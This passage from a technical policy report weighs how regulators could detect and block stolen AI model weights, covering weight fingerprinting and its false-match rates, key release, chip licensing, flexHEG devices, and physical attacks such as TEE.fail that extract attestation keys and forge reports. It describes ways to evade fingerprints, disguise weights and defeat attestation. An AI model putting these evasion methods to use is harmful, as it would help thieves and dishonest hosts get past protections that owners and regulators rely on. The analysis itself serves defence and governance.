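The score is the average over all blocks, and it is near 1 for related models and near 0 for unrelated ones. Without the subtraction, the shared pattern would make unrelated models look slightly alike. In one set of tests, subtracting it reduced the average similarity between independent models from 0.027 to 0.0015.

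To decide what counts as a match, the researchers also score the protected model against *n* models that other people trained independently. A suspect matches if it scores higher than all of them. If the suspect was also trained independently, the chance of a match is at most 1/(*n* + 1), since each of the *n* + 1 models is equally likely to have the top score.

### How well the tests work

Thakur and Khoury trained small language models with about 30 million parameters, then altered them by further training, by merging in an adapter, by pruning 30 to 70 percent of the weights, and by rounding the weights to 8 or 6 bits. Each of the 21 pairs of an original and its descendant scored higher on the test than any of the 24 unrelated pairs. The test also correctly sorted ten public models, three descended from Llama 2 and seven trained independently with a similar design.

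Bin Adil and Aamir tested larger models that people use, many of them with about 7 billion parameters. Their tool, modelDNA, combines four kinds of weight comparison into one probability and reports a match at 0.90 or above. The models included fine-tuned versions, models given long further training, and one built by merging others. The tool identified the right parent for all 13 models in the main test. It made no false match among 107 unrelated pairs, whose highest score was 0.66.

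These are good results, but 107 pairs are too few to establish a very low error rate. With no errors in 107 independent trials, the true rate could be as high as 2.8 percent (at 95 percent confidence), and these pairs weren't independent, since the same models appear in several of them. Bin Adil and Aamir ask readers to take their perfect score as "no errors at this scale".

Results on other models are less clear. *Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory* (2026) reports an AUC of 0.977 on the Llama 3 family, meaning a true claim of descent scored higher than a false one in 97.7 percent of comparisons. An earlier method tested in the same study tended strongly to classify unrelated models as related.

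Chen, Shang and Liu (2026), in *Who Built This Model?*, studied more than 110 pairs of public models and found that tests can also confuse different kinds of relationship. Models of different sizes from one developer, such as the versions of Qwen2.5 with 3 and 7 billion parameters, share a design and a training method but not their starting weights. Older tests had trouble telling these siblings from unrelated models. Chen and colleagues' measure gives siblings higher scores than unrelated models, which helps to identify who built a model. A search for stolen copies would have to set its threshold above the siblings' scores, or it would flag a developer's smaller public model as a copy of its larger secret one.

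### What a match leaves open

A match shows that two models share ancestry but not which came first, because Thakur and Khoury's score is the same in both directions. If a company builds its secret model on a public one, every other model with the same public ancestor may match it too. This could be common, as 华尔街见闻 reports that most open American models with more than 100 billion parameters released in the first seven months of 2026 were adaptations of Chinese models. A blocklist entry for such a model would have to capture what the company added, which is a much smaller difference than that between unrelated models.

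Merged models blend the weights of several parent models, and Bin Adil and Aamir can often estimate the proportions. For Monarch-7B, they recovered shares of 0.371, 0.347 and 0.291, compared with published values of 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30. Someone would have to decide how large a stolen share makes a merged model count as stolen.

Changing a model's structure can prevent a comparison. Thakur and Khoury's method can only compare models with the same number of layers and the same width. modelDNA found no match for SOLAR-10.7B, which its developers had made by expanding a 32-layer model to 48 layers, and reported the differing number of layers as the reason. A registry could respond to such a result by examining the model more closely instead of clearing it.

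Deliberate disguise is harder to deal with than ordinary modification. When Thakur and Khoury rewrote a model's weights without changing its outputs, simple weight comparisons became unreliable or failed, but their own score stayed the same. *SELF* (Zhang, Xu and Zheng, 2025) likewise reports strong resistance to quantization, pruning and fine-tuning. But Bin Adil and Aamir warn that published attacks have beaten fingerprints that researchers had considered robust. They don't claim that their own method would withstand someone with the resources for extensive retraining, which a state that steals a leading model might well have.

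All of these tests also start from an orderly model file. modelDNA, for example, uses the names in the file to match the corresponding parts of two models. Software that inspects a chip's memory may find no such names. Fingerprinting therefore seems much easier to do at a registry, where the applicant must submit the model in a standard form, than on the chip.

### How false matches add up

Even rare errors become a problem when there are many checks. Cankaya expects a verification system to screen millions of workloads a day. Suppose data centers check one million workloads a day, 10 of them run a stolen model, and the test catches all 10.

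| False-match rate | False alarms per day | Share of alarms that are real | Independent models needed to show this rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 10,000 | 0.1% | 99 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 9% | 9,999 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 | 91% | 999,999 |

Even at a false-alarm rate of 1 in 10,000, ten out of eleven alarms would be false. The last column follows from Thakur and Khoury's limit of 1/(*n* + 1) for *n* independent models. Models with a common ancestor do not count separately, so the millions of variants on Hugging Face include far fewer independent models. modelDNA's reference collection has 37 base models. Even if all of them were independent, testing against them could not establish a false-alarm rate below about 1 in 38.

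False matches would be much easier to handle if the registry tested each model once instead of testing every workload. A fingerprint test always gives the same result for the same weights, so if a popular legitimate model falsely matches a stolen one, every workload that uses it will set off an alarm, and one investigation can clear them all. The registry could then add the model's hash to the allowlist, and chips would only have to compare hashes.

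Suppose the registry receives 2,500 new models a day, the pace at which Hugging Face's catalog grew in early 2026. At a false-match rate of 1 in 10,000, it would get one false alarm every four days. At 1 in 100, it would get 25 a day, which a team of investigators could perhaps handle. These figures assume that each new model is compared with only one protected model. Comparing it with 50 could produce up to 50 times as many false alarms.

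The response to an alarm matters as much as the false-alarm rate. An automatic refusal would shut down an honest company's service, whereas a request for more evidence would take some of its time. Cankaya warns that an agreement between states would quickly collapse if a verifier treated every technical fault as a deliberate violation, and proposes that the parties agree beforehand on a series of steps, each requiring more disclosure. Bin Adil and Aamir consider a false accusation worse than a missed match, so modelDNA gives no verdict when the probability lies between 0.50 and 0.90.

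In July 2025, an anonymous group reported that one feature of the weights in Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE had a correlation of 0.927 with the same feature in Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. Correlations between unrelated models were typically between 0.3 and 0.7. Huawei denied that its model derived from Alibaba's. The group's analysis then disappeared from the web, and according to Bin Adil and Aamir, no neutral party could rerun it. A licensing authority would need a procedure for such disputes, including a way for the accused company to have the test repeated.

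### What the owner has to disclose

An owner who registers an exact hash reveals almost nothing, because nobody can work out the weights from it. Registering a fingerprint reveals more. A modelDNA fingerprint takes up about 1.5 megabytes and includes samples of the weights and information about the model's layers. That is a tiny fraction of a 15-gigabyte model, but a developer may regard the number and shape of the layers as a trade secret. Thakur and Khoury's test, as published, takes both complete sets of weights as input.

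Developers worried about theft would not want to send their weights to a registry, which would itself become a target. The registry could run the comparison inside a TEE, or the two sides could use cryptographic private matching. The fingerprints on a blocklist would also have to stay secret, because a thief who had them could check whether an altered copy still matched.

Tests that look only at a model's behavior need less access to the weights. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025) sends the same random prompts to the protected model and the suspect and counts how often their outputs agree. Because any two models will sometimes give the same output, it compares that count with how often the suspect agrees with a set of unrelated control models. The owner only has to let the verifier query the protected model, but the verifier must also be able to query the suspect,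 which a renter running a private service might not allow.

Another behavioral test uses the owner's training records. Examples used late in training leave stronger traces in a model than earlier ones. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) describes how to check whether a suspect model's behavior correlates with the order of the owner's training examples. Because training software shuffles the examples at random, an independently trained model should show no such correlation. To use the test on a secret model, the owner would have to reveal some of the training data and their order to the tester, and many developers guard this information closely.

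### Models trained on another model's outputs

In distillation, a developer trains a new model, the student, to imitate the outputs of an existing one, the teacher. The student may behave very much like the teacher. But if its training starts from random weights, none of its weights are copied from the teacher, so it isn't a copy for the purposes of a license on weights.

The experiments are consistent with this definition. Thakur and Khoury included distilled students among their unrelated pairs, and the students scored near zero against their teachers. Bin Adil and Aamir state that no comparison of weights can detect distillation, because the two sets of weights are not linked. If the developer starts the student from a public model, the tests should link the student to that model and not to the teacher.

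A scheme for stolen weights would therefore do nothing about distillation campaigns against commercial models. It could also mistake distillation for theft if it relied on behavior alone. A company that trained a student model on a rival's outputs may have broken the rival's terms of service, but it has not stolen a weight file. *Implicit Identity Technologies for LLMs* (2026), a survey of fingerprinting methods, lists distillation among the challenges for tests based on a model's internal responses to chosen inputs. A registry that found a match through such a test, or by comparing outputs, would have to compare the weights themselves before concluding that anyone had copied them.

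## How a chip could refuse weights without a license

To stop a thief, a system must refuse to run stolen weights as well as identify them. The easiest method is to encrypt the weights and withhold the key, which developers can do on today's servers. Other designs withhold the chip's computing power, which requires new firmware. Still others put a new processor between the chip and its data, which usually requires new hardware.

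### Keys that only approved machines receive

In key release, the owner encrypts the weights and hands over the key only after a machine passes attestation. NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow*, part of its reference design for protecting models, sets out the steps:

1. The model's owner builds the image of a confidential virtual machine and encrypts the weights. The key goes to a key server, along with a policy that describes the acceptable machines.
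2. The host starts a virtual machine from that image.
3. A verifier checks attestation evidence about the CPU, the GPU and the image against the policy. It rejects old evidence, unexpected firmware and GPUs in an unapproved state.
4. If the evidence passes, a key broker confirms who is asking and sends the key over a secure channel.
5. The virtual machine opens the weights in protected memory and starts answering requests.

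In September 2026 OPAQUE, a confidential computing company, released an open format for such policies called the Weight Custody Manifest (WCM). It is for developers whose customers insist on running a model on their own infrastructure. In *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*, Pogorelec (2026) quotes OPAQUE's Imran Siddique as saying that WCM "protects the model from the customer".

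The manifest identifies the weights and lists the measurements of approved serving programs. The developer and the key's custodian both sign it. A thief might submit evidence from someone else's approved machine, so each machine creates a temporary public key and includes it in its evidence. The broker encrypts the model key so that only that machine can read it.

WCM also requires the machine to renew its permission at fixed intervals after release. If it fails to, it must stop serving the model and wipe the key. In the Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*, Siddique cautions that a change of state in the Python software can't prove that the key has left the machine's memory. An approved serving program that can export the weights could also still do so.

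OPAQUE reports that it ran the exchange on an NVIDIA H100 and on separate AMD and Intel confidential servers. Its public demonstration doesn't use a TEE or load any weights. The broker and the workload run in one ordinary Python process with synthetic evidence and a placeholder key. When Siddique tried it, the broker released the key to the approved program and withheld it after one measurement changed. The 91 public test cases also use synthetic certificates, and they skip the GPU's signatures. These results show that the policy logic works as written, but a developer would have to test the hardware separately.

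Key release can't stop a thief who already has an unencrypted copy of the weights, because the thief can run it without asking the broker for a key. To stop this thief, a scheme has to withhold something the thief can't supply, such as the chip's computing power.

### Licenses for an amount of computation

With offline licensing, a chip works only while it has an unused license from a regulator. The license is a small signed file that can arrive by any route, so the chip needs no network connection. RAND's *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms* and a report from the Center for a New American Security, both from January 2024, gave broad outlines of the idea. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, then worked out a minimal version that a firmware update could deliver:

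1. The chip's owner sends the regulator the chip's ID, perhaps with its location and purpose. An email would be enough.
2. The regulator signs and returns a file containing the chip's ID, a number of clock cycles and a license number.
3. When the chip starts, its firmware checks the signature with the regulator's public key. It also checks that the license is for this chip, and that its number is higher than that of any license the chip has used before.
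4. The firmware records the license number and adds the cycles to the chip's allowance.
5. The allowance shrinks as the chip runs. At zero, the chip stops and looks for another license.

Petrie's example license allows 10^15 clock cycles. A chip running at two billion cycles per second would use them up in just under six days.

This license ends after a set number of chip cycles, not on a set date, so an owner could stockpile licenses and keep running the chip after the regulator had stopped issuing them. Petrie suggests that regulators demand attested proof that a chip has used its old licenses before they issue more. An expiry date would need a clock in the chip that the owner can't reset.

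The chip must also record which licenses it has used, in memory that an attacker can't restore to an earlier state. Petrie proposes using spare one-time fuses, of which a chip may have only tens or hundreds. If each license burned one of 100 fuses, a chip with a working life of five years would need licenses that last at least 18 days on average. This limits how quickly a regulator could cut off a smuggled chip.

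Without rollback protection, an owner could reinstall older firmware that the manufacturer signed before adding the license check. To prevent this, the chip stores the lowest firmware version it will accept in a counter that can only go up. But if a signed release has a flaw, chips that haven't installed the next update can keep running it indefinitely.

Petrie infers from NVIDIA's public documents that the H100 has the security features this design needs, although it isn't clear how much protected memory is free. Petrie roughly estimated that a proof of concept would take three months and a more robust version six, and that deployment would be possible within a year, even on chips already sold. Two years later, Ansari still rates hardware off-switches and remote disabling as needing research and development.

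In the RAND version, as Ansari describes it, an expired license cuts the chip to 1 percent of its performance, so a thief would need 100 chips to do the work of one. RAND compares this with Intel On Demand, which locks some features of Intel's processors until the customer pays for them. The H100 already counts its operations, memory accesses and power use, and RAND suggests adding a limit that a license would set. Ansari considers these counters the weakest option against a determined attacker, because NVIDIA built them for debugging and firmware can access them.

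New chips could have stronger protection. In 2025 Petrie proposed spreading thousands of small security blocks across each chip. Each block would shut down an essential piece of the chip's logic unless it received fresh authorization. With fewer than 40,000 transistors per block, 10,000 blocks would take up at most 0.5 percent of the 80 billion transistors in an H100. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to 4 years to develop on-chip mechanisms, and that it would take another 4 years for enough of the new chips to reach data centers.

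### Licenses that name the weights

These licenses permit any workload, including running a stolen model. Petrie counts this as an advantage because the firmware never has to tell workloads apart, but it also means someone could run stolen weights on rented chips.

*Resourced Authority* (2026) proposes a design for governing AI agents in which each license specifies a model ID, a computing budget, a time window and a policy. An authority issues these licenses online at long intervals, and the accelerator then enforces the budget without contacting anyone during inference.

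To refuse unlicensed weights, the chip, or software that it trusts, must hash the weights, check the hash against the license, and ensure that the chip computes with only those weights. This is harder than adding a model ID to a signed file, which is easy. The chip also needs a rule for work that involves no weights. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a more general version in which a chip starts a workload only if a verifier has signed it. It rates this as moderately feasible and two to five years away, and warns that the verifier may need substantial access to developers' algorithms.

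New firmware might avoid the search for weights on today's hardware by reversing the usual attestation, in which software on the CPU checks a report from the GPU before sending the GPU data. The GPU could also refuse all work until it receives a signed report that an approved serving program is running on the CPU. That program would hash the weights and compare the hash with the license. This combination of existing parts is untested. It would need NVIDIA's cooperation, because the GPU accepts only firmware that NVIDIA has signed. It would also limit renters to approved programs.

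A chip could also check the weights on their way from memory to its arithmetic units. *SILK* (2026) describes a hardware guard that does this to detect tampering. Each segment of the weights has a tag, a short code that depends on the data and a secret key. The guard recomputes the tags as the weights stream past. It holds each output on the chip until the weights used to compute it have passed the check, and discards the output if they fail.

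If an authority issued tags only for licensed weights, such a guard could in principle block an untagged stolen copy. But language models also multiply pieces of data together, for instance when they relate the words of a text, so the hardware has to allow multiplication without weights. A thief could then try to load the stolen weights as user input.

Apple already sells an AI processor whose programs are checked at load time. According to *Apple Neural Engine* (2026), the operating system loads a program onto the processor only if a system service has compiled and signed it on that device. But a developer can submit any neural network that the service's compiler accepts, so a stolen model in the right form would pass the check.

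### A second processor to watch the first

The *flex HEGs memo* (2024) set two conditions for a chip that enforces rules. Nobody should be able to bypass the check, even by sophisticated physical tampering, without permanently disabling the device. Regulators should also be able to change the rules without changing the hardware. Petrie and colleagues later concluded that the full vision was probably infeasible, at least for early devices, partly because a chip can't detect much of what a rule might depend on, such as a user's intent. Their 2025 version of flexHEG can therefore either enforce rules or only produce evidence for outsiders.

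*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes a guarantee processor that checks whether the workload follows the rules. The processor needs a reliable clock, a design that outsiders can audit, and enough computing power to repeat a sample of the accelerator's calculations. The paper suggests roughly 1/192 of the computing power of an NVIDIA Blackwell chip.

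The secure enclosure protects both processors from physical interference. It might contain a fine mesh of conductors whose electrical resistance changes when somebody cuts through it. The device could respond by erasing its keys or destroying the accelerator with a voltage surge. Companies already sell such enclosures for small cryptographic processors, and four devices hold the highest rating under the US standard. AI chips are harder to enclose because they give off up to 1,200 watts of heat, and the enclosure has to let that heat out without leaving an opening for an attacker's tools.

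The interlock could enforce a refusal because it sits on the only path into the accelerator, where the guarantee processor can inspect or stop everything that arrives. To check a weight license, the interlock could hash the weights as they pass. A thief could scramble stolen weights beforehand and unscramble them on the chip, so the interlock would have to treat any large block of undeclared data as suspect.

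Petrie and Aarne propose a rule of this kind for a different purpose, preventing developers from hiding earlier computation in a training run's input data. The device accepts small amounts of unexplained data but keeps a running total. If a license scheme allowed one megabyte per second, loading a one-terabyte model would take almost 12 days, and the running total would reveal it. A chat service could work within that limit because users' prompts are mostly short text, but a service that analyzes video might not be able to.

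The network card may be the most promising place for outsiders to build an interlock that blocks unlicensed weights, because operators can replace the card without redesigning the accelerator. But weights that the renter loads from a drive inside the same server would not pass through the network card, so the card would also have to read the accelerator's memory. NVIDIA's current confidential computing mode blocks third-party devices from reading that memory, so NVIDIA might have to change it.

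Petrie and Aarne compare four ways of adding a flexHEG:

| Change | What it could enforce | Main drawback | Estimated wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software in a TEE | Nothing, but it could prove what ran | A renter can simply use other software | Near term |
| New firmware | Periodic licenses | The chip or component maker has to cooperate, and physical attacks remain possible | 2 to 4 years if integration is easy |
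| Added hardware, such as a new network card | Rules about data entering and leaving | An attacker can separate it from the chip more easily | 2 to 4 years if integration is easy |
| Hardware built into the accelerator | Rules with the best access to the chip's data | Nobody can add it to existing chips | 3.7 to 7.9 years |

The last estimate combines one to four years to change the leading chip designs with 2.7 to 3.9 years for the new chips to replace older ones in frontier development. A thief who only wants to run a finished model could keep using the older chips for longer.

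For a version with a tamper-evident enclosure and an interlock in the network card, they suggest a research program costing $10 million to $100 million. Their estimates for its four projects add up to roughly 50 to 90 person-years, excluding the work of integrating the results. When they wrote, all that existed was a prototype that measures an accelerator's power use in detail.

### Hardware that holds a single model

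The secure weight module is a proposed device that stores a model's weights and does all the computation on them inside a tamper-resistant boundary. Gekker and colleagues want it to resist attacks by the most capable states. A trusted execution environment (TEE) depends on dozens of components, any of which could expose the weights if an attacker compromised it. The module would have no operating system, drivers or general-purpose instructions. Users could send prompts and receive answers through a narrow interface that has no command for reading out the weights.

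Building a tamper-resistant AI chip means sealing the equivalent of a full GPU in an enclosure, which is much harder than sealing a small cryptographic processor. The chip would keep the weights in a write-once store, with fixed pathways that prevent them from reaching the memory for inputs and outputs. A firmware update could not turn an existing GPU into such a device. Gekker and colleagues cite estimates of 18 months to 4 years for tamper resistance against states, and expect the complete module to be several years from production. They suggest a target of less than 10 percent performance loss but give no total cost.

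Like key release, the module protects only the copy of the weights inside it. It would help prevent people from running unlicensed weights on rented chips only if hosts rented out modules instead of general-purpose accelerators and the modules accepted weights only from approved parties.

A company called Taalas makes chips with one model's weights built into the silicon. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) reports that they generate about 17,000 tokens (pieces of text) per second for each user, roughly ten times as many as a GPU. A thief who rented such a chip couldn't load a stolen model onto it, but an honest customer couldn't load a new model either. The chips therefore suit popular models that rarely change, and can't replace the general-purpose chips that most renters want.

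### NVIDIA's limiter on cryptocurrency mining

NVIDIA has already sold chips that deliberately slow some workloads. In early 2021, miners of the cryptocurrency Ethereum were buying up graphics cards meant for video games. That February, NVIDIA released the GeForce RTX 3060 with a limiter that recognized Ethereum mining and cut its speed by about half. It later extended the limiter to other models under the name Lite Hash Rate, and sold separate cards to miners.

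In March 2021 NVIDIA accidentally published a driver that removed the limiter from the RTX 3060 in some configurations. Miners found ways to recover part of the lost speed on later cards, and in May 2022 the mining company NiceHash released software that restored all of it. Four months later Ethereum stopped using mining, which made the limiter pointless.

The mining limiter's failure is relevant to restricting rented AI chips because the miners, like a complicit host, had physical possession of the cards and a financial motive. One working bypass was enough because anyone could download it. The accidentally released driver also shows how a manufacturer's own signed software can undo a restriction. Petrie and Aarne propose a remedy that the mining limiter lacked. Each license would specify the oldest firmware version allowed, so a chip with a flawed version would stop working when its current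 license expired.

The comparison is weak in other ways. NVIDIA had to recognize one well-known algorithm from the way it used the chip. Two language models of the same design perform the same operations in the same order and differ only in their weights, so a limiter that detects patterns of chip use couldn't tell a stolen model from a licensed one. A license for weights would have to rely on hashes or tags instead. An attacker can't fake those by changing the workload, but could still evade the check by hiding the weights from it. Petrie expected offline licensing to be simpler to build than the mining limiter because it ignores the type of work, but a license for specific weights loses that advantage.

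### When a chip refuses legitimate work

Lite Hash Rate could only slow a gaming card down. In Petrie's 2024 design, a chip without a valid license does nothing, and a chip that is switched off loses the rest of its current license. An honest company's service could therefore go down because of a late email or a fault at the regulator. WCM has a similar risk because a serving program that can't renew its permission must stop and wipe the key.

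Large models make such faults more damaging because they run on many chips at once. If one chip in 1,000 wrongly stopped each month, independently of the others, a model that needs 64 chips would have a 6 percent chance of an interruption every month. The risk also grows with the number of Petrie's security blocks on each chip. With 10,000 blocks, a false shutdown rate of one in a million per block would disable about 1 percent of chips. The blocks would have to be extraordinarily reliable, or the chip would have to tolerate a few block failures, which would make it easier to attack.

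The worst error would be a false tamper alarm that permanently destroys an expensive accelerator. Petrie and Aarne therefore ask for very few false positives in both the tamper sensors and the workload checks.

A company whose work is wrongly blocked may not want to reveal that work to prove it is allowed. Petrie and Aarne suggest that the company could instead reproduce the error with a different, harmless workload. This would show that the rule is faulty without disclosing a secret model, but the company's customers would have to wait while it built the example.

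Some designs would let a chip do limited work without a current license. FlexHEG's irrevocably allowed workloads would keep some services running after a license lapsed, and would ease some of the fear that a government could shut down foreign data centers. But because the authority couldn't reliably force owners to update these permissions, any loophole in them might stay open permanently. RAND's fallback would keep a chip running at 1 percent of normal speed, which would be too slow to be useful for most commercial services.

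A grace period seems a better compromise for licenses that name weights. If a chip kept working for two days after a failed check, its operator would have time to look for the cause, and most honest mistakes wouldn't interrupt service. A thief who hoped to run a service for months would gain little from the extra two days, though someone planning a short hacking campaign might gain a lot. The scheme would also have to count failures by customer, or the thief could move to new chips every two days.

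## Where the hardware's evidence can fail

Every design for refusing unlicensed weights depends on evidence from hardware in someone else's building. A thief could try to falsify that evidence, and is much harder to stop if the host helps.

### Dishonest renters and dishonest hosts

A dishonest renter on an honest host's machines can run software and lie about what it does, but never touches the server, and the host will cooperate with investigators. A dishonest host helps the renter, perhaps for money or because its government wants the stolen model to run. This host controls the server's operating system, the network and access to the building, and its staff can open the server and attach hardware to it.

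The regulator who checks a rented server relies on several assumptions, which the two adversaries threaten in different ways:

| The regulator assumes that | Renter on an honest host | Host that helps the renter |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody has copied a chip's signing key | Could buy a similar CPU and take its key | Could take keys from its own servers |
| The approved serving program is running | Needs a flaw in the program or the host's software | Could forge the report |
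| The report comes from the machine doing the work | Could pass on another machine's report if the host doesn't check | Could do so freely |
| Every chip takes part in the scheme | Can't change this | Could leave some chips out |
| The work is what the renter declared | Could lie | Could lie and support the renter's story |

A renter might also gain some of the host's powers by attacking its software. The Hacker News' *New GPUThor Rowhammer Defeats ECC on NVIDIA RTX A6000* (2026) reports an attack on a workstation GPU that gave the attacker full control of the host machine's operating system. The attack uses Rowhammer, which corrupts stored data by disturbing neighboring memory cells, and it defeated the error correction meant to repair such damage. The A6000 has a different kind of memory from the H100, so the result doesn't show that data-center chips are vulnerable. A successful attack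 would also give the renter only the host's software powers, which TEEs are built to resist.

### Why commercial TEEs rely on the host

Server TEEs protect customers mainly from the host's software. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) notes that they are designed for data centers and rely on the operator for physical security.

Ordinary cloud customers can usually assume that nobody will physically tamper with the servers they use. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a review by an engineer whose company uses trusted execution environments (TEEs), describes armed guards, biometric locks and constant surveillance at Google's data centers. Attaching a device to a server there would take several people, any of whom might reveal it. The review also quotes a former Google engineer's argument that a single whistleblower could destroy a cloud company's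 business.

This reasoning fails when the weights are stolen. The renter and the host want the same thing, so no betrayed customer will complain, and the guards work for the adversary.

Intel's first TEE, Software Guard Extensions (SGX), treated the machine's owner as the attacker. According to the blog post *Confidential Computing's Inconvenient Truth* (2026), Intel designed it for copy protection on desktop computers. Servers needed far more protected memory. Chuang and colleagues explain that Intel raised the limit from 512 megabytes to 1 terabyte, and that the server versions dropped the safeguards against altering encrypted memory or replaying old contents. The new encryption is also deterministic, so the same data at the same address always looks the same when encrypted. Someone who can watch the memory traffic can learn from the repetitions.

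### Three physical attacks from 2025

In September and October 2025, two research teams published three attacks that exploit this gap. Each uses an interposer, a small device that sits between the CPU and its memory modules. A team from Georgia Tech and Purdue University developed WireTap, described in SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security*, and then extended it to newer servers as TEE.fail. KU Leuven developed Battering RAM with the University of Birmingham. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) lists the Xeon generations that each attack covers.

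| Attack | Servers affected | Equipment cost | Effect on attestation |
|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | 3rd-generation Intel Xeon with DDR4 memory | Under $1,000 | Exposed an attestation key |
| Battering RAM | Intel and AMD servers with DDR4 memory | Under €50 | Altered or replayed protected memory, which can undermine attestation |
| TEE.fail | 4th- and 5th-generation Intel Xeon, Xeon 6 and AMD Zen 5, with DDR5 memory | Under $1,000 | Exposed Intel attestation keys |

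In the WireTap attack, anyone with the extracted key could pose as genuine SGX hardware, the researchers told The Hacker News (2025). TEE.fail extracted keys from fully updated Intel machines. On AMD machines, it extracted signing keys from software inside a confidential virtual machine. That is a serious failure of secrecy, but it is not the same as exposing AMD's own attestation key.

These studies weaken the argument that such attacks need an expensive laboratory. Chuang and colleagues cite an earlier estimate of about $170,000 for the equipment, but say that hobbyists could now build the equipment they used from second-hand parts. According to the review of TEEs, WireTap takes under 45 minutes and TEE.fail takes about 15.

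AMD and Intel both replied that their TEEs aren't meant to stop physical attacks of this kind. AMD says in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it plans no mitigations. Intel indicated to the TEE.fail team that updating the CPU's built-in code can't change how current chips encrypt memory.

### Forging a license report

Suppose a dishonest host rents out the regulator's example server, which has an Intel CPU and an H100, and extracts the CPU's attestation key. When the regulator sends a nonce, the host writes a false report that an approved serving program has loaded a licensed model, includes the nonce and signs the report with the stolen key. The forged CPU report passes all the regulator's checks, while the server runs stolen weights without any TEE.

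Someone with the attestation key can name any program in the report, which defeats the main protection for the weight hash. According to the review, the TEE.fail team forged a report with nonsensical measurements, and it passed at Intel's highest trust level.

A host can defeat attestation without breaking the GPU, because NVIDIA's confidential computing depends on the confidential virtual machine on the CPU, according to researchers quoted in SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys*. Chuang and colleagues took a genuine attestation with a valid NVIDIA signature from a different computer, presented it as their own, and then ran GPU workloads with no TEE protection.

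The same forgery would defeat a GPU that refused to work until the CPU proved it was running an approved program. A check inside the GPU would be harder to attack this way, because an H100's memory sits in the same package as its processor and has no plug-in modules where an interposer could attach. NVIDIA would have to build this check, and nobody has shown how well it would withstand a determined physical attack.

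### What one exposed key gives away

The damage from an exposed key depends on how many chips share it. If each CPU has its own key, an attacker who extracts one can sign reports only as that CPU. But Chuang and colleagues note that the attacker can sign forged reports on any machine. If the key came from a server with eight GPUs, the attacker could pass off 100 such servers as that one.

The regulator could prevent this by keeping a register of CPUs and the GPUs attached to each. It would then notice that one server seemed to be running 800 GPUs. A host that wanted to cheat on 100 servers would need a key from each, which would take about 25 hours at 15 minutes per server. This gives some protection against large-scale cheating, but a thief whose model needs 16 GPUs would need keys from only two servers.

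Extracting a key does much more damage if many chips share it, because the attacker can then impersonate all of them. In March 2026 the researcher Mark Ermolov announced that he had extracted a "global" SGX key from Gemini Lake, an Intel chip for inexpensive computers. According to the blog post, this compromises the keys built into that whole generation, and no update can replace them because they are fixed in the hardware. Nobody has demonstrated the attack on current server chips.

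Shared keys also make revocation more disruptive. If each chip has its own key, revoking an exposed key affects only that chip. If 100,000 chips share one key, revoking it cuts off all of them, most of which probably have honest owners. A regulator might hesitate to do that to stop a single thief.

Intel had to revoke a genuine key after the TEE.fail researchers set up a bot that used it to produce fake attestations. In a notice to customers, Intel asked verifiers to download the revocation list again after November 9, 2025, so that they would reject the bot's reports. It warned that a sample tool supplied with the bot used an old copy of the list and would still accept them. A verifier that refreshed its list weekly could accept a revoked key for up to seven days.

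Intel knew about this key because the researchers advertised it. A thief would keep an extracted key secret, and reports forged with it would carry valid signatures. The regulator would need some other clue, such as the same CPU appearing to work in two countries at once. An honest host can recover by resetting its Intel server, which gives the server a new identity, but a dishonest host could repeat the attack on the new key.

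### Lists of known machines

A renter who never enters the data center could still buy a CPU, extract its key at home and use the key to sign reports about rented GPUs. The attestation would show a genuine Intel chip, but according to the review, nothing in a standard Intel report distinguishes a server at a commercial host from one in an attacker's garage.

Chuang and colleagues suggest accepting only CPUs on a list of those known to be in physically secure places. This would stop the renter with a CPU at home, because that CPU would not be on the list. To help build such lists, Intel has published a specification called Platform Ownership Endorsement, under which the host signs a statement that it controls a particular CPU. Intel had not yet released the necessary tools when the review appeared, and nobody had announced an equivalent for AMD's confidential virtual machines.

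A dishonest host would sign the statement anyway. A scheme called Proof of Cloud seems more useful against such a host, because human witnesses confirm where each CPU is. But they have to check every CPU, which is impractical on a large scale according to the review. They also confirm only who holds a server on the day they visit, so a dishonest host could attack it the next day.

### How far firmware updates help

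Chipmakers can fix many flaws that attackers exploit through software. Tom's Hardware reports on Fabricked, a 2026 attack that let a malicious host read protected memory on AMD servers and forge attestation reports without physical access. The researchers reported a 100 percent success rate. AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* lists firmware updates for the affected products.

Chipmakers occasionally fix physical attacks that they consider out of scope. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* lists updates from December 2025 for an attack that requires physical access. Other fixes have not lasted. In 2024, researchers broke AMD's protections with $10 of equipment in an attack called BadRAM. KU Leuven reports that Intel and AMD responded with software fixes. The same researchers then got past the updated defenses with another attack, Battering RAM.

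An update also has to restore trust in the chip's reports, since an attacker may have stolen a key before the update. AMD gives each firmware version its own signing key. The chip repeatedly hashes a secret seed, and older firmware receives a value that has been hashed more times. Because nobody can reverse a hash, an attacker who steals an old version's key can't work out a newer one. A verifier can then reject reports from old firmware and trust those from the new version.

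Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, extracted the seed from EPYC Milan, AMD's first generation of processors with this design. Their attack uses only software, but the attacker must control the host's operating system and the firmware stored on the server's circuit board. Anyone with the seed can compute the key for every firmware version, including versions AMD has not yet released. A Milan server's report that it runs the latest firmware is therefore weak evidence when the host is a suspect. The regulator could exclude all Milan processors, including those of honest hosts, or accept reports that a dishonest host could forge.

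Updates don't help if verifiers accept chips that lack them. According to the blog post, the 2022 study *SGX.Fail* found that vulnerable Intel machines still counted as trusted months after researchers disclosed the flaws. A licensing authority would need to set and enforce update deadlines, which would sometimes interrupt an honest host's service.

### Seals and inspections

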